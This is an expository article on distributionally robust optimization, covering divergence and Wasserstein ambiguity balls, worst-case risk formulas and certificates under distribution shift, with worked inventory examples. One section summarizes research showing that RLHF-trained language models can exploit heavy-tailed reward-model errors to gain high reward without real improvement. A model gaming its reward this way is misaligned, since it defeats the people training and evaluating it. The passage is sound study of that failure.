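# Distributionally robust optimization and how far its guarantees reach under distribution shift

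## What a guarantee over a ball of distributions says

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is a branch of mathematical optimization for decisions whose results depend on chance when the decision-maker does not know the probabilities exactly. It considers a set of candidate distributions, rather than a single estimate, and looks for the decision that does best under the worst of them. DRO developed in operations research, for problems such as how much stock to order or how to divide a portfolio. Machine-learning researchers later adopted it because a model is trained on data from one setting and then used in another. Its theorems bound how badly the model can do on average after such a change, provided that the change is small in a precise sense. It is harder to determine which changes meet that condition, especially when an AI system gains new abilities, new tools or new kinds of situation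 to act in.

All of these results use a loss, which is a number that scores a single outcome, with higher meaning worse, and a risk, which is the average loss over a distribution of outcomes. Suppose a shop stocks two units of an item each morning, and customers ask for one, two or three units in a day with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the loss is the number of units the shop fails to supply, the three possible losses are 0, 0 and 1, and the risk is 0.2 units a day. For an image classifier, an outcome is a picture with its correct label. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate.

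### From the sample to P, and from P to Q

The training distribution, P, produced the training and test data. The deployment distribution, Q, produces the situations that the system meets in use. Developers observe neither distribution directly, so a guarantee about deployment may have to account for both the difference between the data and P and the difference between P and Q.

In practice, only a finite sample from P is available, and the average loss on the sample differs from the risk under P by chance. A shop that records demand for 100 days might see demand for three units on 26 of them, when the long-run figure is 20. This sampling error shrinks as the sample grows, and classical statistics has good bounds for it. Distribution shift is the change from P to Q, and collecting more data from P does not reduce it. *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (Weber,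 Li and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a driving system that learns from data collected in the northern hemisphere and might then fail in a desert. More data from northern roads would give a more precise estimate of P, but P would still differ just as much from the distribution of desert driving.

The two gaps are easy to confuse because the same mathematics can serve for both. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) notes that most existing bounds on how DRO generalizes require the set of candidate distributions to shrink around the sample as the sample grows. Such a set protects against overfitting to the accidents of the sample, but not against a shift that stays the same size however much data comes in. The work of Weber and colleagues is a clear exception. They measure shift from P itself, then add a separate statistical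 margin because they can only estimate the mean and variance of the loss. Their bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, for a small δ that the user picks.

### The optimization problem and the certificate

The set of candidate distributions has the name ambiguity set. Writing U for it, θ for the model and ℓ(θ, z) for the loss of that model on outcome z, the DRO problem is:

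minimize over θ: the maximum over Q in U of E_Q[ℓ(θ, z)]

The inner maximum is the worst-case risk. It ranges over infinitely many distributions, and much of the theory consists of duality results that turn it into a problem a computer can solve. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Rahimian and Mehrotra, 2019) places the problem between two older ones. If U contains only the true distribution, the problem reduces to ordinary stochastic optimization, which minimizes average loss. If U contains every distribution on the possible outcomes, only the worst outcome matters, and the problem becomes classical robust optimization. The usual choice in between is a ball, the set of all distributions within some radius r of P.

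A certificate drops the outer minimization. It takes one fixed model, trained by whatever method, and bounds its worst-case risk over one stated ball:

for every Q: if dist(Q, P) ≤ r, then the risk under Q is at most C(r)

Weber and colleagues use essentially this form, and its most important feature is that it is conditional. The proof establishes that if Q lies in the ball, the risk is at most C(r). It gives no reason to believe that Q lies in the ball, which is an empirical claim about the setting where the model will be used. The certificate also gives no information about the risk under a Q outside the ball, which may be far above C(r) or below it. For example, if all the shop's customers suddenly wanted exactly one unit, demand would be far from P but the risk would be zero.

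### Distances that compare probabilities

Everything then depends on what "distance" means. The first family works with the density ratio q(z)/p(z), that is, how many times more likely an outcome is under Q than under P. Suppose that demand at the shop shifts to probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The density ratios are then 0.6, 1 and 2. An f-divergence averages a penalty on this ratio:

D_f(Q, P) = Σ p(z) · f( q(z)/p(z) )

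Here f is a convex function with f(1) = 0, so an outcome that is equally likely under both distributions costs nothing. (For continuous data an integral replaces the sum.) Four choices of f account for most of the literature:

- Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: f(t) = t log t, which gives Σ q(z) log( q(z)/p(z) ).
- Chi-squared divergence: f(t) = (t − 1)², which gives Σ (q(z) − p(z))² / p(z).
- Total variation distance: f(t) = ½|t − 1|, which gives ½ Σ |q(z) − p(z)|.
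- Hellinger distance: f(t) = ½(√t − 1)², which gives the squared distance H² = ½ Σ (√q(z) − √p(z))².

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any one event. Total variation and the Hellinger distance H both range from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no outcome in common. KL and chi-squared have no upper limit. Conventions also differ between authors, so anyone comparing radii across papers has to check the definitions first. *Tutorial* (Duchi, 2020) includes a factor of one half in the chi-squared divergence, so a radius of 0.14 on its scale is 0.28 on the one above.

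### Distances that move probability

The Wasserstein distance starts from the outcomes themselves. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann explain it with two piles of sand, one shaped like P and the other like Q. A transport plan γ specifies how much sand to carry from each place in the first pile to each place in the second. The type-1 Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

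W₁(Q, P) = the minimum over plans γ of E_γ[ d(z, z′) ]

Formally, γ is a joint distribution whose two marginals are Q and P, and d(z, z′) is the ground metric, the distance between individual data points. The natural ground metric for the shop is the difference in units, but images and text have no obvious metric, so the user has to choose one.

### One shift measured five ways

For the shop's shift from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), the KL divergence is 0.3 log 0.6 + 0.4 log 2, or about 0.124 with natural logarithms. The chi-squared divergence is 0.04/0.5 + 0.04/0.2 = 0.28. Total variation is half of 0.2 + 0.2, or 0.2, and the Hellinger distance is 0.173. The optimal transport plan moves 0.2 of the probability from one unit to three, a distance of 2, so W₁ is 0.4.

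Now suppose demand is ten units instead of three on one day in a hundred. A demand of ten has probability zero under P. The new distribution, Q′, is (0.3, 0.3, 0.39, 0.01).

| Distance from P | Q (same three outcomes) | Q′ (1% on a new outcome) |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.124 | infinite |
| Chi-squared | 0.28 | infinite |
| Total variation | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Hellinger | 0.173 | 0.183 |
| Wasserstein, type 1 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

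The ten-unit order has a density ratio of 0.01 divided by zero. In an f-divergence, such an outcome contributes q(z) times the limit of f(t)/t as t grows. For KL, f(t)/t is log t, and for chi-squared it is roughly t. Both grow without bound, so even a one-in-a-billion outcome would make the divergence infinite. For total variation and the squared Hellinger distance, the limit is ½, so the outcome adds only a finite amount.

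The general condition uses two more terms. The support of a distribution is the set of outcomes to which it gives positive probability, and Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P if every event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. Kuhn and colleagues show that a divergence of the KL or chi-squared type can be finite only if Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P. Q′ is not, so it lies outside KL and chi-squared balls of every radius around P. The order of the arguments matters, because the KL divergence taken the other way round, from P to Q′, is only 0.122. Kuhn and colleagues treat the balls defined by this reversed divergence as a separate kind of ambiguity set.

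Total variation stays finite, but this has a drawback, because the worst-case risk then depends on how large demand can be. If demand never exceeds three units, the worst case in a total variation ball of radius 0.2 moves 0.2 of the probability from one unit to three. This gives a risk of 0.4, the same as under Q. But Q′ is also at distance 0.2, and its risk is 0.39 + 0.01 × 8 = 0.47, which is above that bound. If ten-unit orders are possible, the worst case moves the whole 0.2 there and the bound rises to 1.8. If orders have no upper limit, the worst-case risk is infinite. Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, describe this as a practical obstacle for any ambiguity set that admits a small share of arbitrary contamination. Weber and colleagues avoid it by requiring a known ceiling on the loss. According to Kuhn and colleagues, most of the literature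 on total variation balls uses a restricted version that admits only distributions absolutely continuous with respect to the centre, which excludes Q′. So specifying a total variation ball of radius 0.2 does not by itself determine which distributions a guarantee covers.

The Wasserstein distance depends on where the new outcome lies. Moving a hundredth of the probability from three units to ten, a distance of seven, adds 0.07. Had the new order been for a thousand units, W₁ would have been 10.37, while total variation would still be 0.20. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, prefer Wasserstein balls for this reason, arguing that divergences become infinite or reach their maximum once the supports fail to coincide. That claim is too strong, because total variation reaches 1 only when the supports are disjoint, which is far from true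 of the shop's demand. A Wasserstein distance can also be infinite. In the ground metric that Kumar and colleagues use, two data points with different labels are infinitely far apart, so a change in how often each label occurs puts Q outside every one of their balls.

### Origins

Worst-case reasoning about decisions is older than DRO. In work published from 1939 onwards, Abraham Wald developed the maximin rule, which ranks decisions by their worst outcome and uses no probabilities. Herbert Scarf's *A Min-Max Solution of an Inventory Problem* (1958) uses partial knowledge of the probabilities. Scarf considered a seller who must order stock before seeing demand and knows only its mean and variance. He derived a closed-form formula for the order that maximizes expected profit under the worst distribution with that mean and variance. *A distribution-free risk-reward newsvendor model* describes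 the formula as a classical result of inventory management. Rahimian and Mehrotra consider Scarf arguably the first to take the DRO approach, and trace the name "distributionally robust optimization" to a 2010 paper by Delage and Ye.

Ambiguity sets defined by moments, such as Scarf's, always contain distributions that enough data would rule out, because very different distributions can share a mean and a variance. Kuhn and colleagues say this motivated the balls that Ben-Tal and co-workers introduced in 2013, and Wang, Glynn and Ye in 2016, because a ball's radius can shrink as data accumulates. Pflug and Wozabal had already studied Wasserstein-type balls in 2007, for portfolios with finitely many possible outcomes. The approach became practical for continuous data around 2018, when Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, and independently Zhao and Guan, showed that many such problems reduce exactly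 to finite convex programs, which standard software can solve.

### Centre, distance and radius

Stating a guarantee of this kind requires three choices, the first of which is the centre of the ball. P is the natural centre, but it is unknown, so a substitute is often used. Chen and colleagues list the empirical distribution, which gives each recorded example equal weight, a parametric distribution fitted to the data, and a Bayesian prediction. The effect of this choice depends on how distance is measured. A KL ball around the empirical distribution contains only reweightings of the recorded examples. Weber and colleagues observe that every continuous distribution is at the maximum Hellinger distance of 1 from any finite sample, so they centre their ball on P and handle the sample separately.

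The distance determines which changes count as small. Under KL and chi-squared, these are new frequencies for familiar outcomes, while under Wasserstein they are short movements of the data. The radius determines how large a change the guarantee covers. If it is too small, the true Q may fall outside the ball, but a large radius loosens the bound and makes the resulting decisions more cautious. The training sample cannot show which radius is right, because it contains no information about what will happen after deployment. Li and colleagues accept that reliable learning under arbitrary unknown shifts is generally impossible without further information, so they assume that the user knows something about the shift in advance, such as its size or direction.

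## What is proved for balls that reweight the training data

The centre, f-divergence and radius together determine the worst-case risk, and each common divergence has a formula for it. Most of these formulas depend on P only through the size of the losses and how often each occurs, not on the images or sentences behind them. This makes the formulas easy to compute, and it also means that outcomes that never occur under P usually contribute nothing to them.

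### How an adversary reweights P

The literature pictures the inner maximization as the move of an adversary, who picks the Q in the ball with the highest average loss. If Q stays within the support of P, the choice amounts to a density ratio L(z) = q(z)/p(z) for every outcome, and the adversary's problem is:

maximize E_P[L·ℓ] subject to L ≥ 0, E_P[L] = 1 and E_P[f(L)] ≤ r

An upper bound follows in a few lines. The convex conjugate of f is f*(s) = the maximum over t of s·t − f(t), so s·t ≤ f(t) + f*(s) for every s and t. Take any number η and any λ > 0, and apply this inequality with t = L and s = (ℓ − η)/λ. Multiplying by λ and averaging over P gives:

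E_Q[ℓ] ≤ λr + η + λ E_P[ f*( (ℓ − η)/λ ) ]

The right-hand side no longer contains Q, so it bounds the risk under every distribution in the ball. Any λ and η give a valid bound, and the smallest of these bounds equals the worst-case risk. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, build on this duality result, which they take from earlier work by Ben-Tal and co-workers and by Shapiro. If the loss is convex in the model's parameters, the right-hand side is jointly convex in λ, η and those parameters, so standard software can minimize it.

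*Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) also derives the adversary's weights for smooth f and small radii. The density ratio at an outcome is the inverse function of f′, evaluated at (ℓ − η)/λ. The weight therefore rises with the loss, and the shape of f determines how steeply it rises.

For KL, f*(s) is exp(s − 1), and minimizing over η leaves a problem in one variable:

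worst-case risk = the minimum over λ > 0 of λr + λ log E_P[exp(ℓ/λ)]

The adversary multiplies the probability of each outcome by a factor proportional to exp(ℓ/λ), an operation called exponential tilting. Each extra unit of loss multiplies the weight by the same factor. Kuhn and colleagues solve the case in which the loss is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The worst-case risk is then μ + √(2r)·σ, and the worst-case distribution is still normal, with the same standard deviation but with its mean shifted to that value.

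The chi-squared bound needs only the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The increase in risk is E_P[(L − 1)(ℓ − μ)], where μ and σ² are now the mean and variance of any loss under P, and this is at most the square root of the chi-squared divergence times σ. Hence:

worst-case risk ≤ μ + √(r·σ²)

Equality requires weights that increase linearly with the loss, L = 1 + √r·(ℓ − μ)/σ. These weights are valid only if none is negative, which requires √r·(μ − ℓ_min) ≤ σ, where ℓ_min is the lowest possible loss. At larger radii, the adversary can at most reduce the weights of the easiest outcomes to zero, and the true worst case falls below the formula's value. For the shop in the earlier example, μ is 0.2 and σ is 0.4, so the formula gives 0.412 for a ball of radius 0.28. The shift to probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 was exactly at that radius and produced a risk of 0.40, close to the worst the ball allows.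 According to *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Liu, Van Parys and Lam, 2023), the mean plus a multiple of √(r·σ²) also approximates the worst case for other f-divergences when the radius is small.

A simpler ball caps the density ratio at 1/α. It is a limiting case of an f-divergence ball, with a penalty of zero up to the cap and infinity beyond it. The worst-case distribution gives the maximum weight to the fraction α of P with the highest losses, which uses up all the probability, and zero weight to the rest. The worst-case risk is therefore the average loss over that fraction, known in finance as conditional value-at-risk (CVaR).

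Suppose the ball is defined by total variation and losses lie between 0 and 1. The adversary moves probability r from the lowest losses to the highest. This adds at most r to the risk, so the worst case is at most μ + r. The bound is exact if P gives probability r or more to a loss of 0 and some possible outcome has a loss of 1. That outcome needs positive probability under P only if the user has restricted the ball to reweightings.

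### A failure that happens once in a million

Let the loss be 1 if a system fails catastrophically and 0 otherwise, and let the probability of failure under P be one in a million. The table applies the four formulas to this P and to a distribution under which the failure never happens.

| Ball around P | Radius | Worst case if P fails once in a million | Worst case if P never fails |
|---|---|---|---|
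| KL | 0.1 | 1.2% | 0 |
| Chi-squared | 1 | 0.1% | 0 |
| Capped density ratio | 10 | 0.001% | 0 |
| Total variation | 0.01 | 1% | 1% |

In the KL ball, the worst failure probability q solves q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) = 0.1, where p is one in a million. The solution is 0.0119, so the adversary can make failure about 12,000 times more likely. For chi-squared, the standard deviation of the loss is almost exactly 0.001, and adding it to the mean gives 0.1%. The cap of 10 multiplies the failure probability by ten, while the total variation ball adds one percentage point. The four radii are on different scales, so the table does not show which divergence is more cautious.

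The balls also differ in how much the worst case improves when failures become rarer under P. If engineers reduce the failure probability p a thousandfold, to one in a billion, the worst case falls a thousandfold under the density-ratio cap and about thirtyfold, to 0.003%, under the chi-squared ball. Under the KL ball it falls only to 0.68%, because for rare failures it shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/log(1/p). Even if p were 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the KL worst case would be 0.045%.

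If the failure probability under P is exactly zero, however, the KL, chi-squared and capped-ratio formulas all give a worst-case probability of zero at every radius. This is because the balls contain only distributions that reweight what P produces, and no reweighting can make a zero probability positive. The certificate of zero failures therefore assumes that deployment contains no failure that was impossible under P, so it does not show that the system is robust in the ordinary sense.

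Testing cannot establish that the failure probability is zero either. A million independent trials without a failure are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure probability of up to three in a million, and the KL worst case at radius 0.1 is then 1.35%. Someone who instead put the observed failure frequency of zero into the formula would certify perfect safety from the same data.

### Balls that admit new outcomes

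KL and chi-squared balls exclude outcomes absent from the training data because f(t)/t, where f is the function that defines the divergence, grows without limit as t increases. Total variation and the Hellinger distance, which Weber and colleagues use for their certificates, allow such outcomes because they add only a finite amount to the divergence. According to Kuhn and colleagues, reversing the arguments of KL or chi-squared lowers the limit of f(t)/t to 1, so the reversed divergences allow new outcomes too.

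Reversing the arguments of the divergence lets the ball include distributions with outcomes that never occur under P. If a share m of deployment is new and the rest looks like P, the KL divergence from P to Q is −log(1 − m), so a reversed ball of radius 0.1 allows a share of up to 1 − exp(−0.1), or 9.5%. The reversed chi-squared divergence is m/(1 − m), so a radius of 1 allows up to 50%. For the system that never fails under P, the certified bounds would be 9.5% and 50%, where the usual KL and chi-squared balls give zero. The reversed KL ball excludes any distribution that drops an outcome P produces. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, object that the probability it allows on new outcomes depends only on the radius, not on how extreme those outcomes are.

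The contamination set, which the statistician Peter Huber introduced in 1964, admits new outcomes more openly. It contains every distribution of the form

Q = (1 − ε)P + εR, with R arbitrary

A share 1 − ε of deployment follows P, and the remaining share ε may be anything at all. The worst case puts all of R on the most harmful outcome:

worst-case risk = (1 − ε)·μ + ε·(the highest possible loss)

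With ε at 0.01 and losses between 0 and 1, the bound for the one-in-a-million system is again about 1%. Chen and colleagues explain that contamination adds arbitrary mass to P, while the capped density ratio corresponds to trimming, in which the adversary deletes low-loss mass and rescales the rest. A total variation ball of radius ε allows both, so its worst case combines a CVaR term with a term for the highest possible loss.

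If losses have no upper bound, that last term is infinite. Chen and colleagues address this with bulk-calibrated credal sets (a credal set is a closed convex set of plausible distributions). They first use part of the data to build a score for how unusual an outcome is, such as its distance from the mean relative to the spread of the data. They then use held-out data to set a threshold so that, with high confidence, the region below it (the bulk) contains at least a share 1 − γ of P. The adversary may place a share ε of the probability anywhere in the bulk but nowhere else. The worst case is then a weighted sum of the average and highest losses in the bulk, which is finite and quick to compute.

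The certificate from Chen and colleagues needs a separate term for losses outside the bulk. This term is a moment of the loss under deployment multiplied by a power of the probability outside the bulk. For the second moment, it is the root-mean-square loss times the square root of that probability. With 1,000 held-out points and 95% confidence, the method cannot certify a γ below 4.3%. If a further 1% of deployment is contamination that falls entirely outside the bulk, the outside probability can be as high as 5.3%, and the extra term is then 23% of the root-mean-square deployment loss. That loss depends on outcomes nobody has seen. Chen and colleagues accept that neither this moment nor the true ε can generally be determined from the training sample, and they describe the theorem as a structural decomposition when no deployment data are available. Their method makes it possible to include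 contamination in an optimization problem, but it still has to assume how much harm new outcomes can do.

Liu and colleagues note that an f-divergence ball around a finite sample can contain a continuous P only if it contains every distribution. They address this by smoothing the KL divergence, first allowing small movements of the data, measured by the Wasserstein or a similar distance. Enlarging an ordinary KL ball does not help, because at a radius of log n (6.9 for a thousand examples) the adversary can already put all the probability on the worst of n equally weighted examples. Chen and colleagues observed this kind of saturation in an inventory simulation, where a KL-based method gave overlapping results at radii of 5 and 10.

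Divergences also ignore how similar two outcomes are. Gao and Kleywegt compare the grey-level histogram of an image that has lost some contrast with those of the original and of a version too dark to show much detail. The KL divergence from the low-contrast histogram is 5.05 for the original and 2.33 for the dark image, so any KL ball around the low-contrast histogram that includes the original also includes the dark image. The Wasserstein distance is smaller for the original (30.7) than for the dark image (84.0), as expected.

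### Subpopulations and the cost in data

Reweighting describes changes in the mix of a population especially well. If P is a mixture βQ + (1 − β)Q′, so that Q is a subpopulation that makes up a share β of P, then no outcome can be more than 1/β times as likely under Q as under P. Duchi and Namkoong explain that a ball with density ratios capped at 1/α is exactly the set of subpopulations with a share of at least α. If speakers with a certain accent supply a tenth of the recordings, a speech recognizer's average loss on them is at most its average loss over the worst tenth of all recordings. This bound requires no accent labels, but it can be loose because the worst tenth may include difficult recordings from many groups.

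The other divergences need much larger sets to cover the same subpopulations. To contain every subpopulation that makes up at least a tenth of the data, a chi-squared ball needs a radius of 9 and a KL ball needs a radius of log 10, about 2.3. At these radii, the worst-case probability of the one-in-a-million failure is 0.3% for the chi-squared ball and 20% for the KL ball, compared with 0.001% when the density ratio is capped at 10. For a user concerned only with subpopulations, the extra distributions in the KL ball make the worst case much more pessimistic than it needs to be.

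Duchi and Namkoong's main theorem concerns the data needed to learn such a model. They keep the radius fixed as the sample grows, as protection against shift requires. Their divergences have an f that grows like t^k, with k above 1 and chi-squared at k = 2. For these, the worst-case risk has the form:

the minimum over η of η + c·( E_P[ max(ℓ − η, 0)^k* ] )^(1/k*), with k* = k/(k − 1)

Here c depends on k and the radius. Only losses above the threshold η count, and a smaller k raises them to a higher power. For bounded losses and model classes that are not too large, the learned model's worst-case risk exceeds the best achievable by an amount that shrinks like n^(−1/max(k*, 2)), up to logarithmic factors. At k = 2 this is the usual 1/√n rate, so reducing the error tenfold takes a hundred times as much data. At k = 1.5 it takes a thousand times as much, and at k = 1.25 a hundred thousand times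 as much.

Duchi and Namkoong also prove a matching lower bound, which shows that no method can achieve a faster rate across all distributions. When f grows slowly, the adversary can magnify outcomes so rare that a sample of moderate size may contain none of them. KL corresponds to the limit k = 1, where the rate degenerates and the theorem no longer applies. For a particular well-behaved distribution, Duchi and Namkoong recover the 1/√n rate under smoothness conditions.

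Duchi and Namkoong's guarantee for learning requires a finite covering number, the number of functions needed to approximate every possible loss function closely at every point. *Rademacher Complexity for Distributionally Robust Learning* (Zhou and Liu, 2026) shows that even very simple models can fail to meet this requirement. One example is the set of classifiers that answer "yes" inside an interval of the real line and "no" outside it. Any two of these classifiers disagree at some point, where their losses differ by 1, so no finite collection closely approximates them all. Zhou and Liu replace the covering number with Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random signs. Their bound shrinks like n^(−1/(2k*)). For chi-squared this is n^(−1/4), slower than Duchi and Namkoong's n^(−1/2).

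The extension covers more models but at a slower rate, and Zhou and Liu do not prove a lower bound showing that the slower rate is necessary. Their three worked examples are linear classifiers, Gaussian kernel methods and networks with one hidden layer. All three have finite covering numbers under the stated limits on their parameters, so the older argument already applies to them and gives the faster rate.

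### Heavy-tailed losses and language-model training

If losses are unbounded, the worst-case risk can be infinite even over a ball that excludes new outcomes. The KL formula contains E_P[exp(ℓ/λ)], which is finite for some λ only if the probability of a large loss falls at least exponentially fast. If the loss is heavy-tailed, meaning that its probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than exp(−at) for every a > 0, this expectation is infinite for every λ, and the worst-case KL risk is infinite at every positive radius. The chi-squared ball requires only a finite variance for the worst-case risk to be finite, and the capped ratio requires only a finite mean.

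If a loss exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for every t of at least 1, its mean is 1.5 and its variance is 0.75, so the worst-case mean in a chi-squared ball of radius 0.001 is at most 1.53. In a KL ball of any positive radius, the worst-case mean is unbounded. Raising the probability of a loss above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a hundred adds about 15 to the mean, at a KL divergence of 0.15. Raising the probability of a loss above a million to one in 100,000 adds the same 15 at a divergence of only 0.0003. With a high enough threshold, the same method can add any amount to the mean at as small a divergence as one likes.

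*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this for every heavy-tailed distribution and applies it to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training language models. In RLHF, a reward model learns from human judgements to score texts. Developers then train the language model to obtain high scores, minus a penalty proportional to its KL divergence from the model they started with. The penalty is meant to keep the texts within the range where the scores are reliable. Mathematically, the training process takes the adversary's role, but maximizes reward instead of loss.

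Kwa and colleagues write the reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of a text and X is the reward model's error. If X is heavy-tailed under the starting model and V is light-tailed, some policies (ways of generating text) get arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence from the starting model close to zero. Such a policy almost always generates ordinary text and, very rarely, a text with an enormous positive error. Its average true value stays close to the starting model's, because the average of a light-tailed quantity can change only slightly when the KL divergence is small. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

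The result is more encouraging when X and V are both light-tailed and independent, and V has no upper limit. Weakening the penalty then makes the true value of the optimal policy grow without bound. Independence is a strong condition, and Kwa and colleagues think it fails in real reward models. The reward models they measured appear to be light-tailed, so they use this failure of independence to explain why Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that true performance eventually declines as optimization continues.

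Those measurements covered two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. The scores were approximately normal in most of the tests, although the larger model gave an ambiguous result on 30,000 sequences of random tokens. Kwa and colleagues also searched directly for texts with extreme scores. Producing the best of these texts 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average reward by only about 0.026, whereas the gains in the theorem require little KL divergence. However, they could not search all possible texts, and they measured the reward rather than its error.

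The theorem also shows only that bad policies with a small KL divergence exist. Kwa and colleagues expect training with a fixed penalty to drive reward and divergence up together more often. Bounding the reward removes the heavy tail but can introduce another error. In their example, a stock-trading agent whose developers had clipped its reward would have no reason to take huge gains or losses into account.

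## What is proved for balls that move the data

A Wasserstein ball limits how far probability moves but not how much more likely an outcome becomes, so it can include distributions with outcomes that never occur under P. In a type-1 ball of radius r, an adversary can place probability m on new outcomes at distance Δ from the training data as long as m·Δ is at most r. With r = 0.1, up to 2% of the deployment data can lie at a distance of 5, or all of it at a distance of 0.1. A KL or chi-squared ball of any radius excludes both changes.

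The difference matters even when the distribution doesn't shift after training. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015) point out in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* that a large enough Wasserstein ball around a finite sample, unlike a KL ball, contains a continuous P with high confidence, though the radius needed grows with the dimension of the data.

Because a Wasserstein ball admits outcomes that nobody has observed, a Wasserstein bound requires information about the loss at those outcomes, unlike the formulas for KL and chi-squared balls.

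### A bound from the slope of the loss

One way to supply that information is to limit how steeply the loss can rise. A loss has Lipschitz constant L if it never changes by more than L per unit of distance between two outcomes. Let γ be a transport plan that pairs each outcome z under Q with an outcome z′ under P. Then:

E_Q[ℓ] − E_P[ℓ] = E_γ[ℓ(z) − ℓ(z′)] ≤ L · E_γ[d(z, z′)]

For the cheapest plan, the last average is the type-1 Wasserstein distance, which is at most r inside the ball. Hence:

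risk under Q ≤ risk under P + L·r

The shop that stocks two units loses one unit of sales for each unit of demand above two, so L is 1. Its risk under P is 0.2, and a ball of radius 0.4 gives a bound of 0.6. The bound is exact here, because if every customer who wanted three units now wants five, 0.2 of the probability moves a distance of 2 and the risk becomes 0.2 × 3 = 0.6.

Kuhn and colleagues show that the bound is exact for every convex loss with a finite Lipschitz constant, provided that outcomes can lie anywhere in the space. Often no single distribution reaches the worst case, but the adversary can approach it by moving smaller and smaller shares of the probability farther and farther in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The share moved a distance Δ is proportional to r/Δ.

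If outcomes cannot lie that far away, the bound may be loose. Suppose demand at the shop can never exceed three units. Moving probability from two units to three adds one unit of loss for a distance of 1, while moving it from one to three adds the same loss for a distance of 2. The adversary makes the shorter move first, which uses 0.3 of the budget of 0.4. With the remaining 0.1, it moves 0.05 of the probability from one unit to three. The worst-case risk is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.05 = 0.55.

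### The price of moving a data point

The general formula automates this kind of reasoning. It charges the adversary a price λ per unit of distance:

worst-case risk = the minimum over λ ≥ 0 of λr + E_P[ max over z of ( ℓ(z) − λ·d(z, z′) ) ]

Each training outcome z′ moves to the position z where the loss, minus a penalty for the distance moved, is highest. In the shop with a limit of three units, the best penalty per unit of distance is 0.5, which equals the extra loss per unit of distance on the last move. The three terms are 0.5 × 0.4 for the budget, 0.3 × 0.5 for customers who wanted two units and 0.2 × 1 for those who wanted three. They add up to 0.55, as before.

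The right-hand side is an upper bound on the worst-case risk because, for any λ, the loss at z is at most λ·d(z, z′) plus the maximum in the formula, and averaging over the transport plan gives the result. Gao and Kleywegt prove the harder part, that the best such bound equals the worst-case risk, by constructing distributions whose risk comes arbitrarily close to it. Their proof covers very general spaces of outcomes, any centre for the ball, and losses that jump, as long as the loss takes the higher value at the jump.

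They also show that if a worst-case distribution exists for a sample of n examples, there is one with at most n + 1 outcomes. It moves all the probability on each example to a single point, except that one example's probability may be split between two. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) therefore describes the robust risk as an ordinary average loss with each sample replaced by its worst penalized perturbation.

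The result extends to other orders of Wasserstein distance. The type-p distance averages d^p over the transport plan and takes the p-th root, so the formula has d^p in place of d and r^p in place of r. Gao and Kleywegt show that if the loss grows faster than d^p, the worst-case risk is infinite at every positive radius. With a squared-error loss, for example, the adversary in a type-1 ball can move a share r/Δ of the probability by a distance Δ, which adds roughly r·Δ to the risk and has no limit as Δ grows. In a type-2 ball, the share is at most r²/Δ², so the added risk stays finite.

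### When the system has never failed

Now let the loss be 1 in some region of inputs where the system fails and 0 everywhere else. This loss jumps, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant, but the general formula still applies. Suppose that every training point lies at least a distance d from the failure region. Moving a share m of the probability into the region costs at least m·d, and therefore:

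worst-case failure rate in a type-1 ball ≤ r/d

With r = 0.1 and d = 5, the bound is 2%. The adversary reaches this bound if every training point is exactly 5 away. KL and chi-squared balls would give a bound of zero for the same system.

Gao and Kleywegt show that if the distances vary, the points nearest the failure region move first. Suppose the budget r is 0.1, with 1% of the training distribution at distance 1 and the rest at distance 5. Moving the nearest 1% uses 0.01 of the budget, and the remaining 0.09 moves another 1.8%, for a worst case of 2.8%. The simple bound r/d, with d set to the smallest distance, gives 10%. A few unusual training points close to failure can make this bound much larger than the exact worst case.

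The type-1 bound is also weak for certifying very rare failures. At r = 0.1, it falls to one in a million only if the failure region is 100,000 units away. Higher-order distances penalize long moves more heavily, and the type-∞ distance limits the longest move in the plan instead of the average.

| Ball | What the radius limits | Worst-case failure rate | With r = 0.1, d = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | average distance moved | r/d | 2% |
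| Type 2 | root-mean-square distance moved | (r/d)² | 0.04% |
| Type ∞ | largest distance moved | 0 while r is below d | 0 |

The zero in the last row has a different basis from the zero for a KL ball. The type-∞ ball does contain new outcomes, but none of them lies far enough from the training data to be a failure. Kuhn and colleagues give the worst case for this ball in closed form:

worst-case risk = E_P[ max of ℓ(z) over all z within r of z′ ]

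Adversarial training, in which developers train a network on inputs altered slightly to cause errors, tries to reduce the worst-case loss over a type-∞ ball, where each input can move by at most r. A proof that a classifier withstands every such change is therefore also a DRO certificate for that ball. In *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) contrast this limit on each input with the limit on the average change in balls of finite order. They argue that the average limit gives better protection against kinds of attack absent from training.

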